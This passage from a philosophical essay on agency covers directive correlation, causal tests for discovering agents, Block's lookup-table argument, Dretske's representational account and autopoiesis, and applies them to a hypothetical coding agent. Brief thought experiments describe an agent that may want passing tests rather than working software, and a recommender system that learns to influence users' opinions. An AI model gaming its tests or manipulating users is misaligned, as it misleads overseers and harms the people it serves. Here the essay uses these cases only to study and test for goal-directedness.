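The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff proposed such an account in 1950 and called its central idea directive correlation. Suppose a noise on the right makes a mouse bolt to the left, and a cat turns left and catches it. If the noise had come from the left, the mouse would have bolted to the right, and the cat would have turned right and caught it. The earlier event (the noise) affects both the circumstances (where the mouse runs) and the response (where the cat turns). The response is directively correlated with the circumstances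 if, over a range of variations in the earlier event, the two would have changed together so that the outcome stayed the same. That constant outcome is the goal, and it does not have to send any signals.

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel built on Sommerhoff's work. According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), Nagel thought that goal-directed systems have two essential properties. The first is plasticity, the ability to reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points. The second is persistence, the ability to keep to the goal when something disturbs the system, because its parts adjust to compensate. Nagel's example is the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 percent.

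However, a marble in a bowl seems to have both properties. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns there after a nudge. Nagel therefore added a third condition, orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the compensation must be able to vary independently. If you drink a liter of water, your kidneys could fail to respond, and in some diseases they do. But the marble's height on the side of the bowl fixes the force on it by physical law, so no separate adjustment could fail to happen. This seems to be the right way to distinguish the marble from the kidneys, and it also excludes the compass needle. But an observer can hardly apply the condition without knowing something about the parts, so Nagel's account is less purely behavioral than he wanted.

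The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr rejected this approach. He thought feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise. In his view, the process is goal-directed because of an evolved program, mainly a genetic one, which starts it and encodes its endpoint. Nagel replied that we can't observe such a program, and that we judge whether a process has a goal by watching it. Okasha finds this reply unconvincing because it confuses how we tell that something has a goal with what having a goal is. Similarly, developers mostly judge a language-model agent by watching what it does, but this doesn't show that its agency consists in its behavior.

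Counterfactual accounts handle the missing bug better than feedback accounts do. The program would have found a bug in the tax module or the payroll module if either had contained one, so it makes sense to say that it was looking for a bug. But these accounts don't help with impossible goals. Someone who spends years looking for the largest prime number is pursuing a goal, but there is no possible situation in which she would have found it, because there is no largest prime. Her search is easier to explain if a goal is something represented in the searcher's mind.

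Experiments can sometimes reveal which of several outcomes a behavior is directed at. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water during the day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, and that experiments with artificial lamps can establish this because they separate the light from the benefit that normally accompanies it. Wright thought this benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, but Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators.

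### Discovering agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of experiment into a general procedure. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any device could, so its behavior is optimal if we look only at what it does. But if the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and the water would have flowed past it.

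Dennett does not treat his lectern as a believer because ascribing beliefs to it adds nothing to our predictions. Kenton and colleagues say the rock is not an agent because it would not have adapted if the pipe had been wider, which is true whether or not anyone wants to predict the rock's behavior. They say their definition may be an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one interprets Dennett.

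Structural causal models make the idea exact. Such a model is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and chance. An intervention replaces one of the equations. For instance, setting a barometer's needle to "storm" by hand replaces the equation that made the needle depend on air pressure. The weather doesn't change, which shows that the needle does not cause it.

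Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It decides to go left or right (D), but there is ice on the floor. Its final position (X) matches its decision with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it sets out to the right, it gets the cheese either by arriving there when the cheese is on the right or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

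P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Setting out to the left gives it the remaining 0.30, so it should go right. Now suppose that the experimenters move the cheese so that q = 0.1. Going right is then worth only 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and a mouse that is after the cheese will switch to going left. Changing the ice has a similar effect:

| p (goes where it meant to) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Better choice |
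| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In the last row, the cheese is usually on the left, but the ice carries the mouse the wrong way three times out of four, so the mouse does best to set out to the right.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish what happens in a single run from the rules that govern every run. Each object-level variable (D, X and U) has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism is p for X, q for U, and the mouse's decision rule for D. Picking the mouse up once and putting it down on the right is an object-level intervention, and the mouse cannot adapt to it. Moving the cheese for all runs is a mechanism intervention. The experimenters then let the mouse learn over many runs until its habits settle,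 and check whether its decision rule has changed.

Their first algorithm draws a graph of causes from such experiments. It takes two variables at a time, holds all the others fixed, changes one, and draws an arrow if the other responds. For the mouse, it draws arrows from both p and q to the decision rule. In any single run, the mouse decides first and finds the cheese later, but these arrows run the other way, from the rule for the result to the rule for the decision. The graph therefore represents acting for the sake of a result without requiring a later event to cause an earlier one.

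The algorithm then tests which things the mouse wants for their own sake. Suppose the experimenters put the cheese in a random place after the mouse has moved, so that its position no longer affects whether it finds the cheese. The mouse will stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The cheese has no further effects in the model that could be cut off in the same way, so the mouse's response to q must be for the sake of the cheese itself. The authors call this kind of arrow terminal if it also disappears when the mouse's decision no longer affects anything. Their second algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of it. A third converts the labeled graph back into the graph of causes.

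An engineer could use the same test to check whether the accounting program wants the software to work or only wants the tests to pass. Normally an edit makes the software work, which makes the tests pass. She could break the second link by making the tests pass or fail at random, while giving the program another way to see whether the software works, such as running the month-end report. If the program still changes its edits when different ones are needed to make the software work, it wants working software for its own sake. If it stops doing so, it wanted working software only as a means to passing the tests.

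This approach can reveal incentives that a diagram hides. Tom Everitt, a member of the same team, had earlier proposed, with other colleagues, a way to score a system that recommends online content. The score would be the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the system would gain nothing by shifting those opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, which in turn changes the system's policy. The system then adapts to how it influences people, and one can reasonably say that it is trying to influence them.

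They also prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct decisions and utilities, but only under strong assumptions. The agents must choose the best available option after every intervention, and the experimenters must be able to give each variable any rule they like. In effect, the theorem covers only perfectly rational agents, not systems that respond sensibly to some changes and foolishly to others, as people and language models do. The procedure also fails when a human and a robot share exactly the same utility, because it then assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

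### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

A thermostat corrects errors in the room's temperature, so it is teleological by the 1943 standard. Kenton and colleagues deny that it is an agent on its own, because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different consequences. If someone modified the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so on this account the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

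They say the same about reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a system for good results. Most policies learned this way would be different only if engineers retrained them in a different environment. So the training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not. If chess had a new rule that whoever gives checkmate loses, a game-playing network with frozen weights would go on attacking the enemy king, while a network trained under the new rule would avoid giving checkmate. The frozen network's clever reply to a surprising move doesn't show that it is an agent, because it is responding to a new position, not to a change in what its moves lead to. The same may well be true of an individual bacterium. If the sugar it swims toward became poisonous, it would probably keep swimming toward it, although after many generations its descendants might not.

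Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But including that process can change the test's result for almost any object. Suppose a plumber chose the rock to block the pipe. He would have chosen a larger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass the test, while an identical rock that rolled there by chance fails. Nobody would call the plumber's rock an agent. It is more natural to call the plumber one, and the thermostat's designers too, which leaves open whether the purposes of such objects come only from the people who chose or designed them.

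Language models do not fit this scheme well, because they can adapt without any change in their weights. The closest case in *Discovering Agents* is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward each time. Its choice in the second round depends on what it chose and received in the first. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies the choice as a decision and the reward as a utility. The program's code stays the same while it runs, and only its record of past rewards changes.

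A language-model agent also has a record in the text it has read and written so far. Suppose an engineer arranges for the tests to run on a separate copy of the accounting software, so that the program's edits no longer affect the results. One program might go on editing the original for hours. Another might detect that the list of failures never changes, search for the cause, find the copy and edit that. The second program has changed how it acts because its actions no longer had their usual consequences. By the reasoning about the bandit algorithm, it counts as an agent in this respect, regardless of how it was created. This adaptation doesn't appear if we look only at the weights, which stay the same.

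A skeptic could reply that the weights already contained a rule such as "if edits have no effect, look for another copy", which the program picked up from similar problems in training. An engineer could also give a thermostat a second sensor that reverses the switch whenever heating makes the room colder, and it would then adapt to the one change on which the ordinary thermostat fails. But people also rely on what they have learned before, and nobody concludes that they don't adapt. The objection does suggest that the range of changes to which a system would adapt is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. That range is a single change for the improved thermostat and much larger for a language-model agent, though the agent's range probably has gaps that are hard to foresee. The agent also loses what it learns during a task when the task ends, unless someone saves the record.

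### The choice of variables and the meaning of "aware"

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeler includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. A modeler who includes all three variables finds that the blueprint is a decision and that correct readings are its goal. If she leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is still a decision, but its goal is to produce a certain thermometer.

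Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a part called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and a part called the actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, one whose goal is accurate estimates and one whose goal is highly rated actions. A coarser model contains a single agent whose goal is reward. "Discovering Agents" accepts both models as accurate descriptions of the same system.

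A realist can accept this up to a point. Once someone has chosen the variables, experiments determine the arrows, and choosing different words can't make the rock adapt. But no experiment determines which choice of variables is right. Similarly, Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that whether a system shows goal-directed behavior depends on where the observer draws its boundary.

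The account also requires that the system be aware of the change. Without this condition, people would wrongly fail the test. If someone secretly swaps a car's pedals, a driver who wants to stop will press the accelerator. But the condition can't excuse every failure to adapt, or someone could say that the rock fails to adapt only because it is unaware that the pipe is wider.

For the mouse, Kenton and colleagues suggest that awareness could come from repeated trials in which the change is always present. This is a good but partial answer, because it doesn't assume that the system has a mind. The driver could learn about the pedals within minutes, while the thermostat would learn nothing from a thousand winters with a reversed heater. But the number of trials matters, and so does what the system can detect. If the accounting program keeps editing the wrong copy of the code, it may not be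 pursuing working software, or it may have had no way to detect that there were two copies. An engineer could rule out the second explanation by adding a line to the log that identifies the copy the tests use. If the program still edits the wrong one, she has to find out whether it took in that line and ignored it or never took it in, which may require looking inside the program.

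## Agency as a matter of internal representation and control

Suppose an engineer opens up the accounting program and finds only an enormous list that gives the next command for every log the program could have received. The program just looks up each command. It would still repair the software exactly as before, and it would still get around a missing permission or a renamed file, because the list covers those cases too. Many people would then stop saying that the program wanted the tests to pass. If they are right, behaving like an agent in every possible circumstance is not enough to make something an agent.

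### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses such a list to make the best-known argument for this conclusion. Block defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

Block first gives his opponents the best definition of intelligence he can. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. So Block leaves the judge out and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply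 sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He says "capacity" because someone who is paralyzed or pretending to be stupid could still have it.

He then describes a machine that meets this definition:

1. Programmers consider every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of such strings.
2. They keep the strings in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
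3. The judge types sentence A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so he plays brilliantly without needing to understand chess.

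Block argues that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own rather than theirs, just as ours doesn't belong to our parents. The machine wouldn't have to think as we do, since in his view Martians who reasoned by quite different methods could be fully intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing behavior, such as looking up stored responses, rule intelligence out.

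Block extends the argument to movement by imagining Martians whose eyes send the brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures. Only a finite number of such series can occur in any finite time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each and build a robot that acts just like a person.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a body that looks human but has a radio link in place of a brain. A computer on Mars receives the signals from its senses and looks up which movements to send back. The intentional stance would predict this body's behavior as well as it predicts any neighbor's, yet it seems wrong to say that the body or the computer wants anything. The distance doesn't explain this, because if a living Martian chose the movements, there would be an agent on Mars using the body as a tool. Similarly, whether the accounting program involves an agent depends on how its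 network selects commands, even if the network is in a distant data center and the commands run on the company's computer.

### Two replies for the interpretivist

An interpretivist can reply that nobody could ever build Block's machine. Suppose the judge had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each turn, and the machine stored a single reply to each possible conversation so far. It would have to store this many replies:

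| Exchanges | Replies to store |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 1 million |
| 5 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | about 10³⁰ |
| 27 | about 10⁸¹ |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸⁰ |

If a judge could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each exchange, and there were one exchange a minute, the machine would need more replies in less than half an hour than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). A real judge can choose from far more than 1,000 remarks.

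This doesn't save the definition that Block attacks. His machine is far too large to exist, but it is logically possible, and a definition of intelligence should be right about imaginary cases too. An interpretivist could also require that whatever produces a believer's behavior be small enough to build, but this is already a condition on what is inside. The reply works better as a defense of Dennett's claim that, in practice, a system needs a complicated interior to behave as we do. A language model with a trillion weights can't store a separate reply for every possible conversation of even five exchanges. It could still have memorized the solutions to common bugs and fail on unusual ones, so the engineer can rule out Block's machine without ruling out a smaller version of it inside the program.

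The other reply is that thinking did produce the machine's behavior, since the programmers had to work out every answer before the conversation began. On this view, the intentional stance works on the machine because it tracks the programmers' real thoughts about what Aunt Bertha would say. Block can accept all of this. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, except that the people behind a radio hear the question before they think of the answer. If this reply is right, intelligent behavior is still linked to thought, but we can't tell whose thought it is from behavior alone, without knowing how the machine got its answers.

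### When a representation explains a movement

An essay by Block in the edX course *24.09x Minds and Machines* gives a simpler example of why causes matter. The same motions could be a throw or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on which mental state produced them. Fred Dretske developed a theory of action from this idea, chiefly in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999). He held that a movement is an action if an internal state causes it because of what that state represents.

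The word "because" is important here. In one of Dretske's examples, a soprano shatters a glass by singing a high note. The word she sings has a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever it meant. In the same way, a state in an animal's brain could represent food and cause the animal to move without causing it *because* it represents food. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks Dretske's theory into three conditions and illustrates them with a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

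- An internal state is correlated with something in the environment. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when there is a red pellet in front of it.
- The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state. The bird learns to peck.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation. If that visual state had not gone together with tasty pellets, the bird would not have learned to peck when in it.

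Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause explains why something happens now, and a structuring cause explains why the system is set up so that this trigger has that effect. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and switches on the heating. The cold is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the work of the designer, who connected the strip to the switch because its bending indicates the temperature, so the reason for the connection is the designer's rather than the thermostat's. The sight of a pellet triggers the bird's peck, but the structuring cause is the bird's own experience of what accompanies that sight.

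Dretske denies agency to plants for a similar reason. The scarlet gilia changes the color of its flowers at the height of summer, so it must have an internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change. But natural selection among the plant's ancestors set up this connection, and the plant itself did not learn it.

According to Butlin, Dennett objected that it is not clear why learning should count toward agency when evolution and design do not. One answer is that if evolution and design also counted, thermostats and plants would be agents. Butlin considers this answer simple but unsatisfying, and it will not persuade anyone who already thinks a thermostat is a very simple agent. A better reason may be that a system that learns depends less on what its designers knew, but Butlin admits there is more to say.

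Butlin thinks the theory is too broad in another respect. AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learned to answer "panda" when its units are in a pattern correlated with pictures of pandas. It meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. He therefore also requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's answer has no effect on which picture it gets next, so it can't learn to give one answer for the sake of a later one. Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning, a claim Butlin finds surprising.

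Reinforcement learning can teach a system to do this. In a common method called Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a player can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or pick up a key worth nothing that opens a chest worth 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it opens the chest, the error is 10, so the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for picking up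 the key rises to 2.25. The program now prefers a worthless key to a coin, because of what the key leads to.

Engineers could record what this program does in every situation and train a second network to copy it, in the way that AlexNet learned its labels. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, even though it does everything the original does, because its training was not sensitive to what the actions led to. In principle, the two networks could end up with the same weights, so that only their histories differed. Someone who accepted Block's argument because she thought that agency depends on what happens inside a system would then have no reason to agree with Butlin that only one of them is an agent.

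### Degrees of agency, and language models

Dung combines the two approaches by dividing each of his five dimensions into levels. He is an interpretivist only about the lowest level of goal-directedness. A chess program reaches this level, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it has no state that it keeps seeking out. The higher level requires the system to represent how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to choose an action by combining these representations. A system that has only learned which action usually works acts out of habit and doesn't meet this requirement.

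Psychologists can distinguish goal-directed action from habit in animals with devaluation experiments. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant to it away from the lever. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it will press less as soon as it returns to the lever, before it can learn from experience that pressing is no longer worthwhile. A rat that presses out of habit will keep pressing. So facts about internal representation can affect behavior, though it takes the right test to detect the effect.

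Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as a precondition for all the other dimensions. A robot that chose its movements at random might move and affect the world without help, but it would not be an agent. At the demanding end, he holds that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and to endorse or revise them, is sufficient for intentional agency. He leaves open whether his dimensions capture what agency really is or are just useful for comparing systems, so realists and interpretivists could both adopt them.

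Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They split this into whether the models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

They take five conditions for representation from rival philosophical theories. An internal state must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognizable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, based partly on experiments in which researchers altered a network's internal states and its output changed accordingly. This is a strong case against the view that language models represent nothing. But much of the evidence for different conditions comes from different models, including a small one trained only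 on moves in the board game Othello, so it doesn't show that any single state in the accounting program meets all five.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on dispositions to act. Coding agents break a task into parts, write a plan, follow it and try again when something fails, behavior that is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. However, the agents' goals come from the user's prompt, they often remember nothing from one session to the next, and training may have given them a patchwork of tendencies instead of one coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is that a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently.

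They suggest two explanations for this instability. Each session may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or all the sessions may share one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The second explanation needs careful testing, since almost anything a model writes might please somebody. The first fits the accounting program better, but it still requires the program's goal to stay the same under small changes of wording within its five hours of work.

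Goldstein and Levinstein expect this question to be easier to answer for those who think beliefs are internal representations than for interpretivists. Researchers have far less evidence about how language models behave than about how people behave, but they can inspect every number inside a model.

### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for an internal criterion that doesn't mention beliefs or desires. They sort systems by how they transform an input I into an output R, with ε standing for random noise:

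- A Class I system has no memory and only scales its input: R = αI + ε. Anyone who knows α can work out the input from the output, apart from the noise.
- A Class II system changes the input in a way that one can't simply reverse, and may remember past inputs, but it always follows the same rule T: R = T[I] + ε.
- In a Class III system, the rule itself changes in response to the system's own output: Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ), where G determines how the rule changes from one moment t to the next.

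They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. One of their examples is a simulated electronic component that adjusts its sensitivity to recent activity. They also reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of the system.

Their criterion probably does not avoid this dependence. For example, a device might start by multiplying its input by 2, and halve the multiplier whenever its output exceeds 10. If the input is 8 twice in a row, the device gives 16 and then 8. We can say that its rule changed from "multiply by 2" to "multiply by 1", which puts it in Class III. Or we can say that it stores a number and always follows one rule, which is to multiply the input by the stored number and then halve that number if the result is more than 10. That puts it in Class II. Every system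 that fits their formula for Class III can be redescribed this way, because we can treat T as part of the system's memory and G as its fixed rule.

Kagan and colleagues' own examples have a related problem. They list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats under Class II, but engineers use both names for a device that switches the heating fully on or fully off. By their definition, even the simplest thermostat seems to belong in Class II, since knowing only that the heating is on doesn't tell you whether the room is at 12 degrees or 15.

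They could reply that the rule is whatever changes slowly and the memory is whatever changes quickly. In a neural network, the rule would then be the weights, and the memory would be the activity that passes through them. Many engineers would find that division natural, and once someone has made it, experiments can show whether the rule changes. But someone has to decide how slowly a thing must change to count as part of the rule. With its weights frozen, the accounting program is in Class II if the text it has read counts as memory, but in Class III if that text counts as part of the rule by which it handles the next result.

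### Verdicts on the five cases

A rock gets warm in the sun, so its internal state carries information about its surroundings. But the rock is not an agent on Dretske's theory, because that state has no learned connection to anything the rock does. A thermostat's internal state does control something, but only because a designer connected it.

Butlin counts a game-playing network with frozen weights as an agent because its past learning still explains its moves. Kenton and colleagues generally do not, because the network would not adapt if the rules changed. The positions are reversed for a bandit algorithm, whose choices affect its rewards but not its later situation. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies a decision and a utility there, while Butlin generally denies that such programs are agents.

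In 2022, Butlin also denied that language models trained only to predict text are agents, because their outputs had no effect on their later inputs during that training. That reason would not apply to the accounting program if its developers had also trained its model on whole tasks, rewarding it when its edits led to working software. On Dung's dimensions, a plain chatbot has no efficacy, because it can only give text to a person who may or may not act on it. The accounting program has some efficacy, since it changes the files itself, but it can't start work until someone gives it a task.

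The bacterium is the most awkward case for Dretske. Its internal states guide it toward food, but evolution set up these connections. Many bacteria also adjust the sensitivity of their receptors to recent conditions. Unless that counts as learning, a bacterium doesn't act by Dretske's account. A program that has taught itself chess meets all three of his conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues would count the bacterium as an agent but not the chess program.

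## Agency as the self-maintenance of a living individual

Some philosophers and biologists think a system has goals of its own only if its existence depends on what it does, because otherwise nothing can go well or badly for it. A bacterium that keeps failing to find food starves, whereas a program that has taught itself chess still has its weights after losing a game and can play the next one just as well. In their view, this difference explains why the bacterium is an agent and the program isn't.

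### Systems that produce themselves

A living cell has to keep working to remain a cell, unlike a parked car, which stays a car for years without doing anything. The cell's proteins break down, and it must make new ones from the food it takes in, using other proteins that it also made. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of organization autopoiesis, or self-production. *OpenLife* (2026) points out that the idea characterizes life by how its processes are organized, not by any particular material. So it doesn't by itself rule out a living thing made of metal.

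Biologists in this tradition use "autonomous" in a more demanding sense than engineers, who call a car autonomous if it drives without a driver. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* adopts Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno's definition, on which an autonomous system maintains itself by generating its own constraints on the matter and energy that flow through it. A cell's membrane is such a constraint. It lets food in and keeps enzymes from drifting away, and the cell uses some of the food to rebuild the membrane.

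Moreno and Etxeberria argue in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005) that in the simplest organisms, building the body and acting on the surroundings are one activity, which we separate only in thought. Sensing and moving use the same kinds of chemical process as the rest of metabolism. Some larger organisms that depend on movement evolved a specialized system for sensing and moving. This system no longer operates through metabolic processes, although metabolism must still build and sustain it.

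### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, criticize most definitions of an agent for relying on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. They start from the definitions' shared idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. From this they derive three conditions that they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

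The first is individuality, meaning that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer as a workplace, but these objects form one thing only because they are useful to her. A cell, by contrast, makes its own membrane, and its need for some chemicals and not others determines what in its surroundings matters to it.

Barandiaran and colleagues support this condition with an argument that resembles one by the philosopher Hans Jonas. If a system were an individual only because an observer treated it as one, we would have to ask what made the observer an individual. If the answer were a second observer, we would need a third, and so on without end. The argument shows that some individuals must set their own boundaries, but not that every agent must, since people who set their own boundaries could also set a robot's.

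Interactional asymmetry, the next condition, means that the system is the source of what it does. One might think that the source is whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it. Statistics on what influences what don't settle the matter either, because someone diving into the sea and someone falling off the same cliff move in almost the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the asymmetry by the system's ability to change the terms of the interaction. They write the interaction itself as

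dS/dt = F_Q(S, E) and dE/dt = G_Q(S, E),

where S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. These two equations treat both sides alike. The agent differs from its environment because it can alter some of the conditions, p, during an interval T:

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

The diver's muscles push her off the rock, which changes how gravity acts on her. She controls almost nothing on the way down, but she caused the fall.

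The remaining condition, normativity, requires that the system regulate its interaction by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they aren't actions, because she doesn't regulate them by any norm of her own.

Barandiaran and colleagues test the conditions on five cases:

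| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if this benefits the cell |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | yes | no, the mother is | yes |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | yes | yes | yes |

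A rock is not an agent on this account because it does nothing to produce or maintain itself. A thermostat fails for the same reason, and a person chose the temperature that counts as success for it. Barandiaran and colleagues also say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimizes a function that someone else fixed. This excludes the game-playing network.

### How a bacterium climbs a sugar gradient

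The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella, which are long thin filaments. It swims roughly straight when they turn one way, and when some of them turn the other way, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar is rising, which brings it closer to the sugar even though it can't steer. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometers a second, for two seconds when heading toward the sugar and for one second when heading away. After one run each way, it is 40 − 20 = 20 micrometers closer.

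A bacterium swimming toward sugar appears to us to be climbing a slope in space, but Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it detects only whether a quantity is going up or down over time. It still meets their conditions for agency. It makes its own membrane and machinery, and it changes its own rate of tumbling. Sugar is good for it, without any designer or observer having to decide so, because it would eventually stop existing without food.

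Barandiaran and colleagues' table specifies chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals) that depends on metabolism. This condition matters because the mechanism that controls a bacterium's flagella could in principle respond to sugar outside the cell whether or not the cell could use it. The bacterium's behavior would then be more like a reflex, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify adaptive behavior whose mechanism works independently of the rest of the organism. If such behavior didn't count as agency, we couldn't tell whether a bacterium was an agent by watching it swim toward food. We would have to find out how its sensors and its metabolism affect each other.

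They then combine the conditions in a definition that doesn't mention action or goals. A system is an agent in its dealings with an environment if:

- it is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if cut off from the network;
- it needs certain conditions that depend on its environment;
- it modulates its interaction with the environment in a way that helps to maintain some of its own processes.

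Read loosely, the definition would make a candle flame an agent. The flame's heat turns wax into vapor, the vapor burns, and the burning produces more heat, so the processes depend on each other. The flame also makes the air above it rise, which draws in the oxygen it needs. The obvious objection is that a flame can't change what it does when oxygen runs short. Barandiaran and Moreno, in *Adaptivity*, hold that metabolism can explain where norms come from, but that adapting also requires a regulatory subsystem. That requirement would exclude the flame. But "Defining Agency" also says that regulation must not come from a central controller with a fixed norm of its own, because such a controller would in effect be outside the system. An agent therefore needs a regulating part that the state of the whole can influence, and it isn't clear how much influence is enough.

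### Applying the conditions to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to ChatGPT. They admit that it is hard to deny agency to such systems if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world. Their case against ChatGPT's agency therefore won't persuade anyone who holds that view and sees no need for self-maintenance.

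They find that ChatGPT clearly fails the individuality condition. People build it and keep it running, and its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text being processed, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. *Position* (2025) warns against treating language-model agents as normal agents and raises a similar problem. The underlying models keep no state between calls, choose words partly at random and react to small changes in wording, so it is hard to identify one continuing agent and its boundaries. For example, if a company runs five copies of the accounting program from the same weights, it is not obvious whether it has five agents or one.

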